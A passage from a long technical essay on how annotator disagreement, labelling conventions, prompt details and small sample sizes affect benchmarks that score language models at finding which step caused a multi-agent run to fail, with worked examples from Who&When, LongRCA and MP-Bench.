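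- In nine runs, the agents tried several strategies, and each strategy had its own point of failure.
- In five, responsibility was unclear between the agent that gave an instruction and the one that carried it out.
- In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step.

In one run, the two candidate labels are 27 steps apart. At step 24, an agent ignored an instruction to unzip a file. The team later switched to writing code, and the published label marks the faulty code at step 51. Both steps are mistakes, and which one to label depends on whether the first strategy's failure still counts after the agents have switched to another.

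Ma and colleagues then compared how often two models matched the published labels, with three attempts per run.

| Runs | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 with uncertain labels | 24% | 7% |
| 15 with more certain labels | 44% | 53% |
| All 29 | 34% | 31% |

The last row pools the two groups. GPT-4o is slightly ahead on the whole set, but GPT-5 is ahead on the runs whose labels Ma and colleagues trust. Anyone using this benchmark to choose a model would therefore choose differently depending on whether the disputed runs were included.

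The reversal is suggestive, but it rests on only a few answers. GPT-4o leads by seven answers out of 42 on the uncertain runs, and because each run contributes three answers, as few as three runs could account for that lead. GPT-5 leads by four answers out of 45 on the other runs.

The drop in accuracy on uncertain runs is larger, but the labels may not be the only reason. Ma and colleagues had compared the models' answers with the labels to find out why scores were low, so they may have looked harder for problems in runs where the two differed. The more certain runs also seem to be easier. In five of those 15, the labelled step is where a content filter blocked a call to the language model. A blocked call leaves an obvious trace in the log, so an annotator or a model can find it without understanding the task.

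### Scores that depend on the instructions

Ma and colleagues also changed the prompt. The original prompt gave the model the whole log without numbering the steps, so the model had to count them. In 14% of the Magentic-One runs and 21% of the runs from generated teams, the model named a step beyond the end of the log. Ma and colleagues first numbered the steps, then added a summary of the guideline that the human experts had followed.

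| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Magentic-One runs | Generated teams | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0% | 15.3% | 12.4% |
| With step numbers | 20.7% | 40.5% | 34.2% |
| With step numbers and guideline | 23.6% | 35.5% | 31.7% |

The last column weights the two groups by their number of runs.

Step numbers alone account for most of the rise from 6% to 24% on the Magentic-One runs. The original scores therefore depended heavily on whether the model could count entries in a long log, which has little to do with diagnosing failures. The annotators' guideline added about three points on these runs and took away five on the others. Scores varied by about that much between repeated attempts, so these results are weak evidence that the model needed to know the annotators' rules.

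The Who&When guideline may also be too vague to help much, since it tells annotators to choose the most serious mistake without defining seriousness. A more specific rule can have a large effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up and handing the customer to a human. No single action had ruined these runs, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up. A model that didn't know this convention tended to choose an earlier step.

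When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral-Small-24B the benchmark's convention for which step to blame, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of 34 airline runs and from 5% to 31% on a set of 39 runs from a larger agent. The gains came from applying the convention, not from a better understanding of what went wrong. In most of its earlier "errors" on the first set, the model had chosen a step by a different criterion.

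Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by giving every method the same written definition that the annotators used. A low score would then be better evidence that the method analyzed the run incorrectly. Without that definition, a method can score higher by happening to follow the annotators' convention, and a method trained on the labels has an advantage over one that is only prompted.

### When rankings survive noisy labels

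Noisy labels can still rank methods correctly. If no method shares the annotators' mistakes, each method's observed accuracy is its true accuracy multiplied by the same *c*, the fraction of labels that are correct. With 63% of labels correct, methods with true accuracies of 50% and 40% would score about 32% and 25%, which is far too low but in the right order.

The ranking of methods can change if one method shares more of the annotators' mistakes than another. Suppose again that 60% of labels mark the cause and 40% mark the first visible symptom. Method X finds the cause in 50% of runs and names unrelated steps in the rest. Method Y finds the cause in 40% of runs and names the symptom in the rest.

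- X matches 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the labels.
- Y matches 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the labels.

Y scores much higher than X even though X is better at diagnosing failures. More runs of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested whether LongRCA's ranking of methods depends on which student's label they use. They picked one of the available human labels at random for each of the 294 runs, scored all six methods again, and repeated this 10,000 times. RCTA came first every time on exact steps, and 99.68% of the time when answers within five steps counted as correct. Its lead over the next method was between 3.1 and 8.8 percentage points in 95% of the repetitions. The order of all six methods stayed the same in 98.4% of repetitions on exact steps, but in only 72.2% with the five-step window.

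This is good evidence that RCTA's first place doesn't depend on a lucky choice among the students' labels. It can't rule out the situation with methods X and Y, because every repetition uses labels from the same pool of students. If both students marked the symptom, the symptom is scored as the correct answer in all 10,000 repetitions.

The repetitions also keep the runs fixed, and the choice of runs matters more. With the final labels, RCTA leads ECHO by 4.8 points on these 294 runs. If the two methods' successes were unrelated, the 95% margin of error from sampling the runs would be about six points either way, so these runs alone would not show which method is better. The full benchmark shows that RCTA is better, since its lead there is 11 points with a margin of about three.

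Even with perfect labels, a ranking can depend on which failures the benchmark's designers included. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined AFTraj, whose test set has 108 planted errors and 55 natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that looked only at the words in one turn at a time both scored 50.3%. The classifier did better on planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on natural failures (54.5% to 20.0%). If the test set had included a few more natural failures, GPT-4.1 would have ranked higher.

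### Sampling error

Who&When has only 184 runs, so an accuracy of 46.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 54%. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, the best score is 36.2%, with a wider interval of about 25% to 49%. Luo and colleagues scored 46.7% with one model and 46.2% with another, a difference of one run.

If two methods are tested on separate samples of 184 runs, a difference smaller than about ten points could easily be due to chance. Testing them on the same runs usually makes smaller differences detectable, because the comparison then depends only on the runs where one method is right and the other is wrong. On a 200-run subset of LongRCA, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, RCTA alone was right on 39 runs and ECHO alone on 11. This gives RCTA a 14-point lead, with an interval of 7.5 to 20.5 points, which is hard to explain by chance.

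With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the counts were 36 and 16. Testing many differences makes some likely to look significant by chance, so Zhang, Feng and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. The lead remained significant when they corrected for 20 comparisons of step accuracy (*p* = 0.008), but not when they also counted 20 comparisons of agent accuracy (*p* = 0.06). A ten-point lead on 200 runs can therefore be borderline.

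Noisy labels make small benchmarks less informative because they shrink the measured gaps between methods. With perfect labels and a separate sample for each method, researchers would need about 390 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time. If only 63% of the labels were correct, they would need about 790 runs per method.

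Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, reached a similar conclusion about a dataset for detecting controversial topics. Given the level of agreement among its annotators, researchers could no longer use the dataset to distinguish the leading techniques with confidence, and Foley called for more data. Who&When may be close to that point for methods that score within a few percentage points of each other.

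Methods that use language models also vary in score between attempts. In three attempts at the same 30 runs, RCTA scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%. A benchmark result from a single attempt doesn't show this variation, and none of the intervals above account for it.

### Scores without reading the run

A score is hard to interpret until we know how well a method could do without understanding the run. Random guessing is one comparison, but labels are rarely spread evenly over the steps, so a simple rule based on position can do better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule, for example always naming the first, middle or last step.

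On Who&When, always naming the first step is right in 16% of runs from generated teams, and always naming the last step is right in 12% of Magentic-One runs. Neither rule requires reading the log, yet the second beats the best 2025 result on the Magentic-One runs in the main comparison, which was 8.8%. Later methods clearly do better than these rules.

Position matters much more when the labels follow a convention about where runs end. In the customer-service runs, which mostly ended with the agent giving up, always naming the last step scored between 67% and 96%. But when Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, they could verify a decisive step in only 66. On verified failures, the simple position rules did little better than chance. The rules' high scores came from the labelling convention, so a model that scored 80% on the full set might have learned only that convention.

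Planted errors can leave other clues. In one part of Who&When Pro, the logs contain the agent's reasoning up to the planted error and none after it. Xu and Gao found that the last step with reasoning was the labelled error in 310 of 311 runs. They trained two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error and left the error unchanged, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on these labels, lost at most nine points.

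The scoring rule can also hide a lack of skill. In the *Aegis* benchmark, a model has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation and can get partial credit. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% under this rule, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

Tolerance windows raise the same concern. Besides the whole-record and step-by-step prompts, Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested one that repeatedly asked GPT-4o which half of the remaining record contained the mistake. The table compares all three on the Magentic-One runs. The last column shows scores for random guessing. The exact score is the one they reported, and the others are rough estimates that assume the five length groups in their analysis are equally large.

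| Answers counted as correct | Whole record | One step at a time | Repeated halving | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 4.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Within 1 step | 12.1% | 14.7% | 13.8% | about 10% |
| Within 2 steps | 19.8% | 16.4% | 19.0% | about 17% |
| Within 5 steps | 43.1% | 33.6% | 36.2% | about 33% |

The ranking of the prompts depends on the window, which is how far an answer can be from the labelled step and still count as correct. The step-by-step prompt, which shows one step at a time, is best when answers must be exact or within one step. The whole-record prompt is best for windows of two steps or more. With a five-step window, the step-by-step prompt scores 33.6%, which is about as good as guessing. Nearly all of its increase from 7.9% comes from the wider window.

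The same window is stricter on LongRCA's much longer runs, where a random guess would fall within it only about 7% of the time. Accuracy within five steps is therefore not comparable between the two datasets.

Always naming the most common role for each type of task gives a baseline agent accuracy of 40.3% on LongRCA. (The students' agreement on the exact step was also 40.3%, but the two figures are unrelated.) The baseline has a slight advantage because it uses role frequencies from the answer key. All five earlier methods still scored far below it, between 19.0% and 27.5%.

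RCTA scores 51.1%, getting 124 more runs right than a baseline that always names the same role. Travel-planning runs account for 108 of those 124. On the 128 software-repair runs, RCTA gets only two more right than the baseline, and on the service tasks both score 82.4%.

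## Using disagreement instead of removing it

Most benchmark teams settle their annotators' disagreements before release because exact-step accuracy needs one correct answer per run. The resulting answer key doesn't record why the annotators disagreed, although the right way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Suppose that three annotators read the hotel run from an earlier section and mark three different steps. There are at least three possible explanations:

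- **Someone missed evidence.** The annotator who marked the booking at step 8 may not have noticed that the listing gave a nightly price. Someone should point out the line and let the annotator correct the label.
- **They followed different rules.** One annotator looked for the origin of the error (step 2) and another for the agent whose job was to catch it (step 6). The benchmark's designers should choose a rule, or keep a separate answer for each.
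- **The run had several causes.** In the version with a wrong price and a wrong weekend, either error would have ruined the booking. The key should accept both.

Real benchmarks seem to contain all three, judging by the reasons that Ma and colleagues gave for doubting some of the Who&When labels.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", in which people give different answers for good reasons. Plank avoids calling this variation "disagreement" because the word implies that only one answer can be right. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) draws a similar line between ambiguity in the task, described as largely unavoidable, and random mistakes by annotators, which better working conditions can reduce. Failure attribution doesn't fit this division neatly, because much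 of its ambiguity comes from a missing rule that the benchmark's designers can supply.

Labeling rules can also hide information. Aroyo and Welty (2015) found in *Truth Is a Lie* that more detailed guidelines made annotators agree more without improving the labels. One guideline they cite told annotators to treat locations as permanent, so Monica Lewinsky counted as located in Washington in a sentence about her getting away from the city. The rule "always mark the earliest error" would have the same effect on the hotel run with two errors. Everyone would mark the price, and the answer key would leave out the wrong weekend. This objection to rules is weaker when annotators disagree about what "responsible" means, because nothing in the log can settle that.

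### Telling errors from valid answers

The best-developed method for separating errors from valid variation comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators labelled the items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense.

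A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it no longer accepts their own reason for it. Otherwise the label stays, and an item can keep more than one.

In one item, the passage says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the passage gives no maximum. One answered "contradicts" and one "supports". On the second reading, the last two annotators each rejected their own reason, so only "neither" remained, even though two other annotators had accepted the reason for "contradicts".

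The annotators withdrew 129 of 878 distinct labels, or 15%, and these errors affected 38% of the items. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, though removing unpopular labels would raise it whether or not they were errors. So error accounted for a substantial part of the original disagreement, though a substantial part had other causes.

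The test can mislead, because an annotator may stand by a mistake or abandon a good answer after reading someone else's. But a team could use it on failed runs with little change. Months after the first round, each annotator would see every marked step with its reason and judge whether the reason holds. If the person who marked the booking now says that they overlooked the nightly price, that label was an error. If the annotators who marked steps 2 and 6 both stand by their reasons, the team can check whether the reasons depend on different rules. With failed runs, the team can also test a label by correcting the step and running the agent again, which isn't possible with labels on sentences.

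The second round took each VariErr annotator about 15 hours, compared with 26 for the first. Distrusting any label that only one person chose would take less time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried ranking labels by how few annotators had chosen them. Of the top 100, 42 were errors, against about 15 for a random ranking. Labels with one supporter are therefore worth rechecking, but discarding them all would have removed more valid labels than errors. The definition of an error also explains part of the link between low support and error, since a label with one supporter counts as an error if that person changes their mind.

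Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data with a statistical model that separates four influences on a label: the item's difficulty and the annotator's stable tendencies, momentary lapses, and own interpretation of the item. Whether items or annotators varied more depended on how they defined an error. Items varied more than annotators when an error meant departing from the consensus (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale), but annotators varied far more than items when it meant rejecting one's own earlier label (1.19 and 0.05).

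Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects consistent differences between people, but they base this on only four people. One annotator who often had second thoughts could account for much of the 1.19. They warn that the components are hard to separate when there are few annotators or few repeated labels, and they describe their diagnostic as evidence rather than proof. Most agent benchmarks are in a worse position because many of their runs have only one independent label, which isn't enough to tell a hard run from a careless annotator.

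Annotators' lapses may matter more than benchmark teams assume. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Asking each annotator to label a few runs a second time would show how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from lapses.

Language models can do some of the checking. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had four models write reasons for VariErr labels and then judge those reasons. The models produced reasons for nearly every possible label, so a plausible reason from a model is weak evidence that a label is valid. Their scores were also lenient when they judged one reason at a time, averaging 0.71 to 0.85 out of 1. The averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when each model saw all its reasons for an item together. Even so, removing the errors the models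 detected improved a model trained on the data more than removing those the human annotators detected. A model checking a failure label should probably also see the competing steps and reasons side by side.

### The Dawid and Skene model

When a second round is too expensive, statistics can sometimes show which annotators to trust. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model in 1979. It assumes that every item has one unobserved true label and that each annotator has a fixed pattern of mistakes. A table called a confusion matrix describes that pattern, giving the probability of each answer for each possible true label.

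Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo classify failed runs as planning errors or tool errors, and that the two kinds are equally common.

| Annotator | Answers "planning" when the truth is planning | Answers "planning" when the truth is a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% | 30% |
| Ben | 60% | 30% |
| Cleo | 90% | 5% |

For one run, Ada and Ben answer "tool" and Cleo answers "planning". To weigh the two possible truths, we multiply the starting probability by the probability of each annotator's answer:

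- Planning: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072
- Tool: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.012

The probability of a planning error is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.012), or about 85%. Cleo outweighs the other two because she almost never answers "planning" when the true cause is a tool error.

In practice, nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, so the method estimates them together with the true labels:

1. Start with a guess for each run, such as the share of votes for each answer.
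2. Treat those guesses as the truth and work out each annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probabilities for each run, as above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, uncertain runs count as fractions. Suppose three runs have probabilities of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.10 of being planning errors, and Cleo answered "planning", "planning" and "tool". Her estimated rate of recognising planning errors is then (0.85 + 0.95) / (0.85 + 0.95 + 0.10), or about 95%.

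The method can recover good labels from mediocre annotators, but only if their mistakes are independent of each other given the correct label. If Ada and Ben both habitually mistake symptoms for causes, each seems to confirm the other, and the method may conclude that Cleo is the unreliable one. It also can't represent a run with two right answers because, as Xu and Jurgens explain, models of this family treat all disagreement as noise around one hidden label.

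### Adapting the model to step numbers

The example works because "planning" means the same thing in every run. The same step number can refer to different actions in different runs, which was already a problem for kappa, so there is no fixed confusion matrix to estimate for each annotator. A matrix for just one 150-step run would have 150 rows with 149 free numbers in each, or 22,350 in all, but each annotator supplies only one label for that run.

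A workable substitute needs quantities that keep their meaning from run to run. Xu and Jurgens describe simpler models that give each annotator a single accuracy. We could add one more number, for whether the annotator's mistakes tend to fall before or after the true step. Let annotator *a* find the true step with probability *r*ₐ and, when wrong, choose a later step with probability *l*ₐ. If *z* is the true step, the probability that *a* marks step *t* is:

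- *r*ₐ, if *t* = *z*
- (1 − *r*ₐ) × *l*ₐ / (number of steps after *z*), if *t* is later
- (1 − *r*ₐ) × (1 − *l*ₐ) / (number of steps before *z*), if *t* is earlier

If *z* is the first or last step, all the mistakes go in the only available direction.

Suppose that Ada marks step 2 of the ten-step hotel run and Ben marks step 6, so a vote would be tied. Each is right 60% of the time, and 90% of their mistakes mark a step that is too late. If the true step is 2, Ada is right and Ben has made a typical late mistake, which has probability 0.6 × (0.4 × 0.9 / 8) = 0.027. If the true step is 6, Ben is right and Ada has made a rare early mistake, which has probability (0.4 × 0.1 / 5) × 0.6 = 0.0048. If all ten steps were equally likely before the labels were seen, step 2 now has a probability of about 70% and step 6 about 12%.

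Estimating this much is realistic. The 22 students in the main round of LongRCA each supplied about 61 labels and took part in about 28 pairs on average. Xu and Jurgens report that such models work best when annotators' parameters come from a shared distribution. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which would help with so little data.

Like the agreement statistics, however, this model can't detect a tendency that all the annotators share. To detect one, the team would need some runs where the answer is known, for example because the error was planted or the step passed a correction test. The model would also treat an annotator who deliberately marks the last chance to prevent the failure as someone who marks steps too late by mistake, so the team should group the labels by the rule each annotator followed before fitting it.

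### Scoring against several answers

If valid disagreement remains, the answer key can keep it in two ways. An accepted-answer set lists every defensible step, and a method scores 1 for naming any of them. A soft label also records what share of annotators chose each step, and a method scores higher the more closely its probabilities match those shares.

Let *p*(*t*) be the share of annotators who choose step *t*, and *q*(*t*) the probability that the method gives it. Three common scores are:

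- **Cross-entropy:** −Σₜ *p*(*t*) ln *q*(*t*)
- **Manhattan distance:** Σₜ |*p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)|, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no step in common
- **Wasserstein distance:** the smallest total distance, here in steps, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other

Lower is better for all three. Suppose, as in the previous section, that 50% of annotators would choose step 2 of the hotel run, 30% step 6 and 20% step 8. A method gives these steps probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Its top answer is step 6, so it scores 0 on exact match if the key lists only step 2, and 1 if the key accepts all three steps. Its Manhattan distance is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The first row of the table shows this prediction, and the other rows are for comparison.

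| Prediction | Exact match | Set match | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% step 2, 60% step 6, 10% step 8 | 0 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Same split as the annotators | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 only | 1 | 1 | Infinite | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Step 6 only | 0 | 1 | Infinite | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Step 4 only | 0 | 0 | Infinite | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Cross-entropy gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.03 here instead of 0, and it gives an infinite penalty for naming any single step with certainty if even one annotator chose another. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that replaced cross-entropy because earlier work had found it counterintuitive. The competition used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale.

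Wasserstein distance is a poor choice for step numbers because it treats them as a scale. In the table, it gives step 4 as good a score as step 2, the most popular answer, because step 4 lies between the annotators' choices. No annotator blamed step 4, where the planner only adds the room to the itinerary. Manhattan distance gives step 4 the worst possible score.

Set match is easier to explain and suits methods that return a single step. But a random guess would hit one of three accepted steps in a ten-step run 30% of the time, so a benchmark that uses sets should report the chance rate. It also needs a rule for which steps to accept. Accepting every step that anyone marked would include labeling errors, so the second-round test from VariErr would be a better filter. Soft labels need the same filter, because otherwise a method earns credit for predicting how often people misread the log.

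### What three annotators can reveal

The soft label in the example depends on knowing how a large group of annotators would choose, but most benchmarks have only one to three labels per run. With three annotators and the same 50/30/20 split, all three would choose the same step 16% of the time, and the run would look unambiguous. A step that 10% of annotators would choose has a 73% chance of not appearing among three labels. Even unanimity is weak evidence of broad agreement, because if only 37% of annotators favoured a step, all three would choose it about one time in twenty.

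Scores against such a small sample are very noisy. If a method predicted the true 50/30/20 split exactly, its Manhattan distance from the labels of three annotators would average 0.66. That is worse than the 0.6 in the first row of the table, where we compared a flawed prediction with the true split. The average would be 0.80 with two annotators and about 0.24 with twenty. Longer runs can make scoring harder, since the annotators' choices may be spread over more of the 150 steps.

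Aroyo and Welty found that, in a task with 16 medical relations to choose from, the distribution of answers stabilized at about 15 to 20 people per sentence. They note that this number probably depends on the subject. At LongRCA's 30 to 40 minutes per reading, 15 readings of all 1,140 runs would take between 8,500 and 11,400 hours. Doing the same for only 50 runs would take a feasible 375 to 500 hours and would show how often long runs have several popular answers.

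Disagreement between annotators can also help in training models. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) surveyed and compared ways of training on conflicting labels. Training directly on soft labels worked best when a large dataset had many judgements per item from good annotators. Otherwise, combining soft labels with a single reference label generally gave the best accuracy. Failure attribution datasets don't meet all the conditions for training on soft labels alone.

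An alternative is to predict what a particular person would answer. In the 2025 competition, the three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined them into a distribution. However, Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the test included only annotators whose earlier labels the systems had seen. For failed runs, a benchmark could instead ask what someone following a stated rule would mark. That question can be answered for new annotators too, and it separates differences in rules from differences in judgement without requiring fifteen readers.

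### MP-Bench

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduced MP-Bench, the first failure attribution benchmark designed to keep annotators' disagreements. It contains 289 runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same sources as Who&When. The 169 runs from Magentic-One average 33 steps, and the 120 from teams generated by CaptainAgent average 8.

Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read every run independently. The researchers recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and screened them with interviews and trial annotations. The experts judged every step instead of choosing one responsible step. They explained why each step they marked was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

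Among the steps that at least one expert marked:

- 56.1% had a mark from one expert,
- 27.8% had marks from two, and
- 16.2% had marks from all three.

Based on these shares, when one expert marked a step, each of the others had about a 48% chance of marking it too. The percentages leave out steps that nobody marked, so we can't correct them for chance agreement.

The benchmark ranks the marked steps by how many experts chose them. To get a language model's ranking, the researchers ask it three times to list all the errors in a run and count how often each step appears. They compare the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure used to evaluate search engines. Each step in the model's ranking has a gain that grows with the number of experts who marked it. nDCG divides each gain by log₂(position + 1), so steps near the top count more, then adds up the results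 and divides the sum by the highest possible sum.

Suppose three experts marked step 2 of the hotel run, two marked step 6 and one marked step 8, while a model ranked them 6, 2, 8. If each step's gain is the number of experts who marked it, the model's total is 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39. The ideal order gives 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76, so nDCG is 0.92. An exponential version puts more weight on agreement, with gains of 7, 3 and 1 for three, two and one experts, and gives an nDCG of 0.84.

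The table gives nDCG for the first five positions, with both kinds of gain.

| Ranking | Magentic-One, exponential | Magentic-One, linear | Generated teams, exponential | Generated teams, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
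| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the scores are well above random. The exception is o3-mini's linear-gain score on the generated teams, which is slightly below random. Combining one answer each from GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the exponential score on Magentic-One runs to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best single model.

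### Whether single-answer keys explain the low scores

The MP-Bench researchers draw a strong conclusion from these results: that earlier reports of models struggling at failure attribution were largely a product of how the benchmarks were designed. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. On Who&When, models identified the labelled step about as often as random guessing.
2. Experts often disagree about which steps led to a failure.
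3. Much of that disagreement is legitimate, because experts have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.
4. A key with one answer therefore marks many reasonable answers wrong.
5. When the key keeps all the experts' answers, models score far above random.
6. So the single-answer keys, and not the models' abilities, explain most of the low scores.

The first two premises accurately describe the 2025 results and MP-Bench, but the third is much less certain. The instructions asked the experts whether each action was "correct (0) or incorrect (1)", not which mistake decided the outcome, and gave them no shared standard for either. One expert might mark a detour as incorrect even though the agents later recovered from it, while another might ignore it. That disagreement would come from the experts using different rules, which clearer instructions could fix, and wouldn't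 show that the failure had several causes.

Lone marks may also be errors. An expert who judges 33 steps in half an hour can easily misread one, or overlook a mistake that a colleague catches. Users of the benchmark can't tell these errors from real differences of opinion, because the experts never reconsidered their marks.

The MP-Bench researchers have several answers to this. They deliberately gave the experts no shared perspective, because a rule would have forced them to agree. Aroyo and Welty make a similar complaint about guidelines. The researchers screened the experts carefully, and every mark comes with a reason and a better action. The ranking gives less weight to marks made by only one expert. The models' reasons also matched the experts' well. A GPT-5.1 judge rated the match at an average of at least 7.4 out of 10 for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the models' order changed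 little with other judges.

The care they took makes it unlikely that most lone marks are careless, but a written reason doesn't guarantee that a mark is correct. Every label in VariErr also came with a reason, and the annotators later rejected 11% of their own labels. The researchers also point out that a model's answers vary across repeated samples, much as the experts' marks differ from each other. But elsewhere they describe repeated sampling as capturing mainly random variation, so the similarity could equally reflect noise in the human marks.

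A different problem with the fifth premise is that nDCG and accuracy are not on the same scale. In the worked example, the model's first choice was not the experts' first choice, so its exact-step accuracy would be 0 while its nDCG was 0.92. Comparing each score with its own random baseline helps, but the gap is still hard to interpret. Long runs remain difficult even when the key accepts many answers. With exponential gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers about 36% of the distance from the random score to a perfect one on Magentic-One runs, and about 69% on the generated teams.

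Besides having a different answer key, MP-Bench used newer models than the original Who&When study, sampled each one three times, and asked for every error instead of one. Its prompt template also numbers the steps. That alone could matter a great deal, because GPT-4o's accuracy on the long Who&When runs more than tripled when Ma and colleagues numbered the steps. In LongRCA, the best method scored below even the lowest accuracy ceiling that the students' disagreement implied, so disputed labels can't explain all of its errors.

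The MP-Bench data would allow a fairer test. Researchers could score the same model answers twice, first against a single step per run and then against all the steps the experts still defended after a second round. If the models' lead over random guessing grew substantially with the second key, the single-answer key would explain much of the shortfall. Researchers could also score each expert's marks against a ranking made from the other two. A model's 0.44 would be close to expert performance if the experts scored 0.5, but far below it if they scored 0.9.
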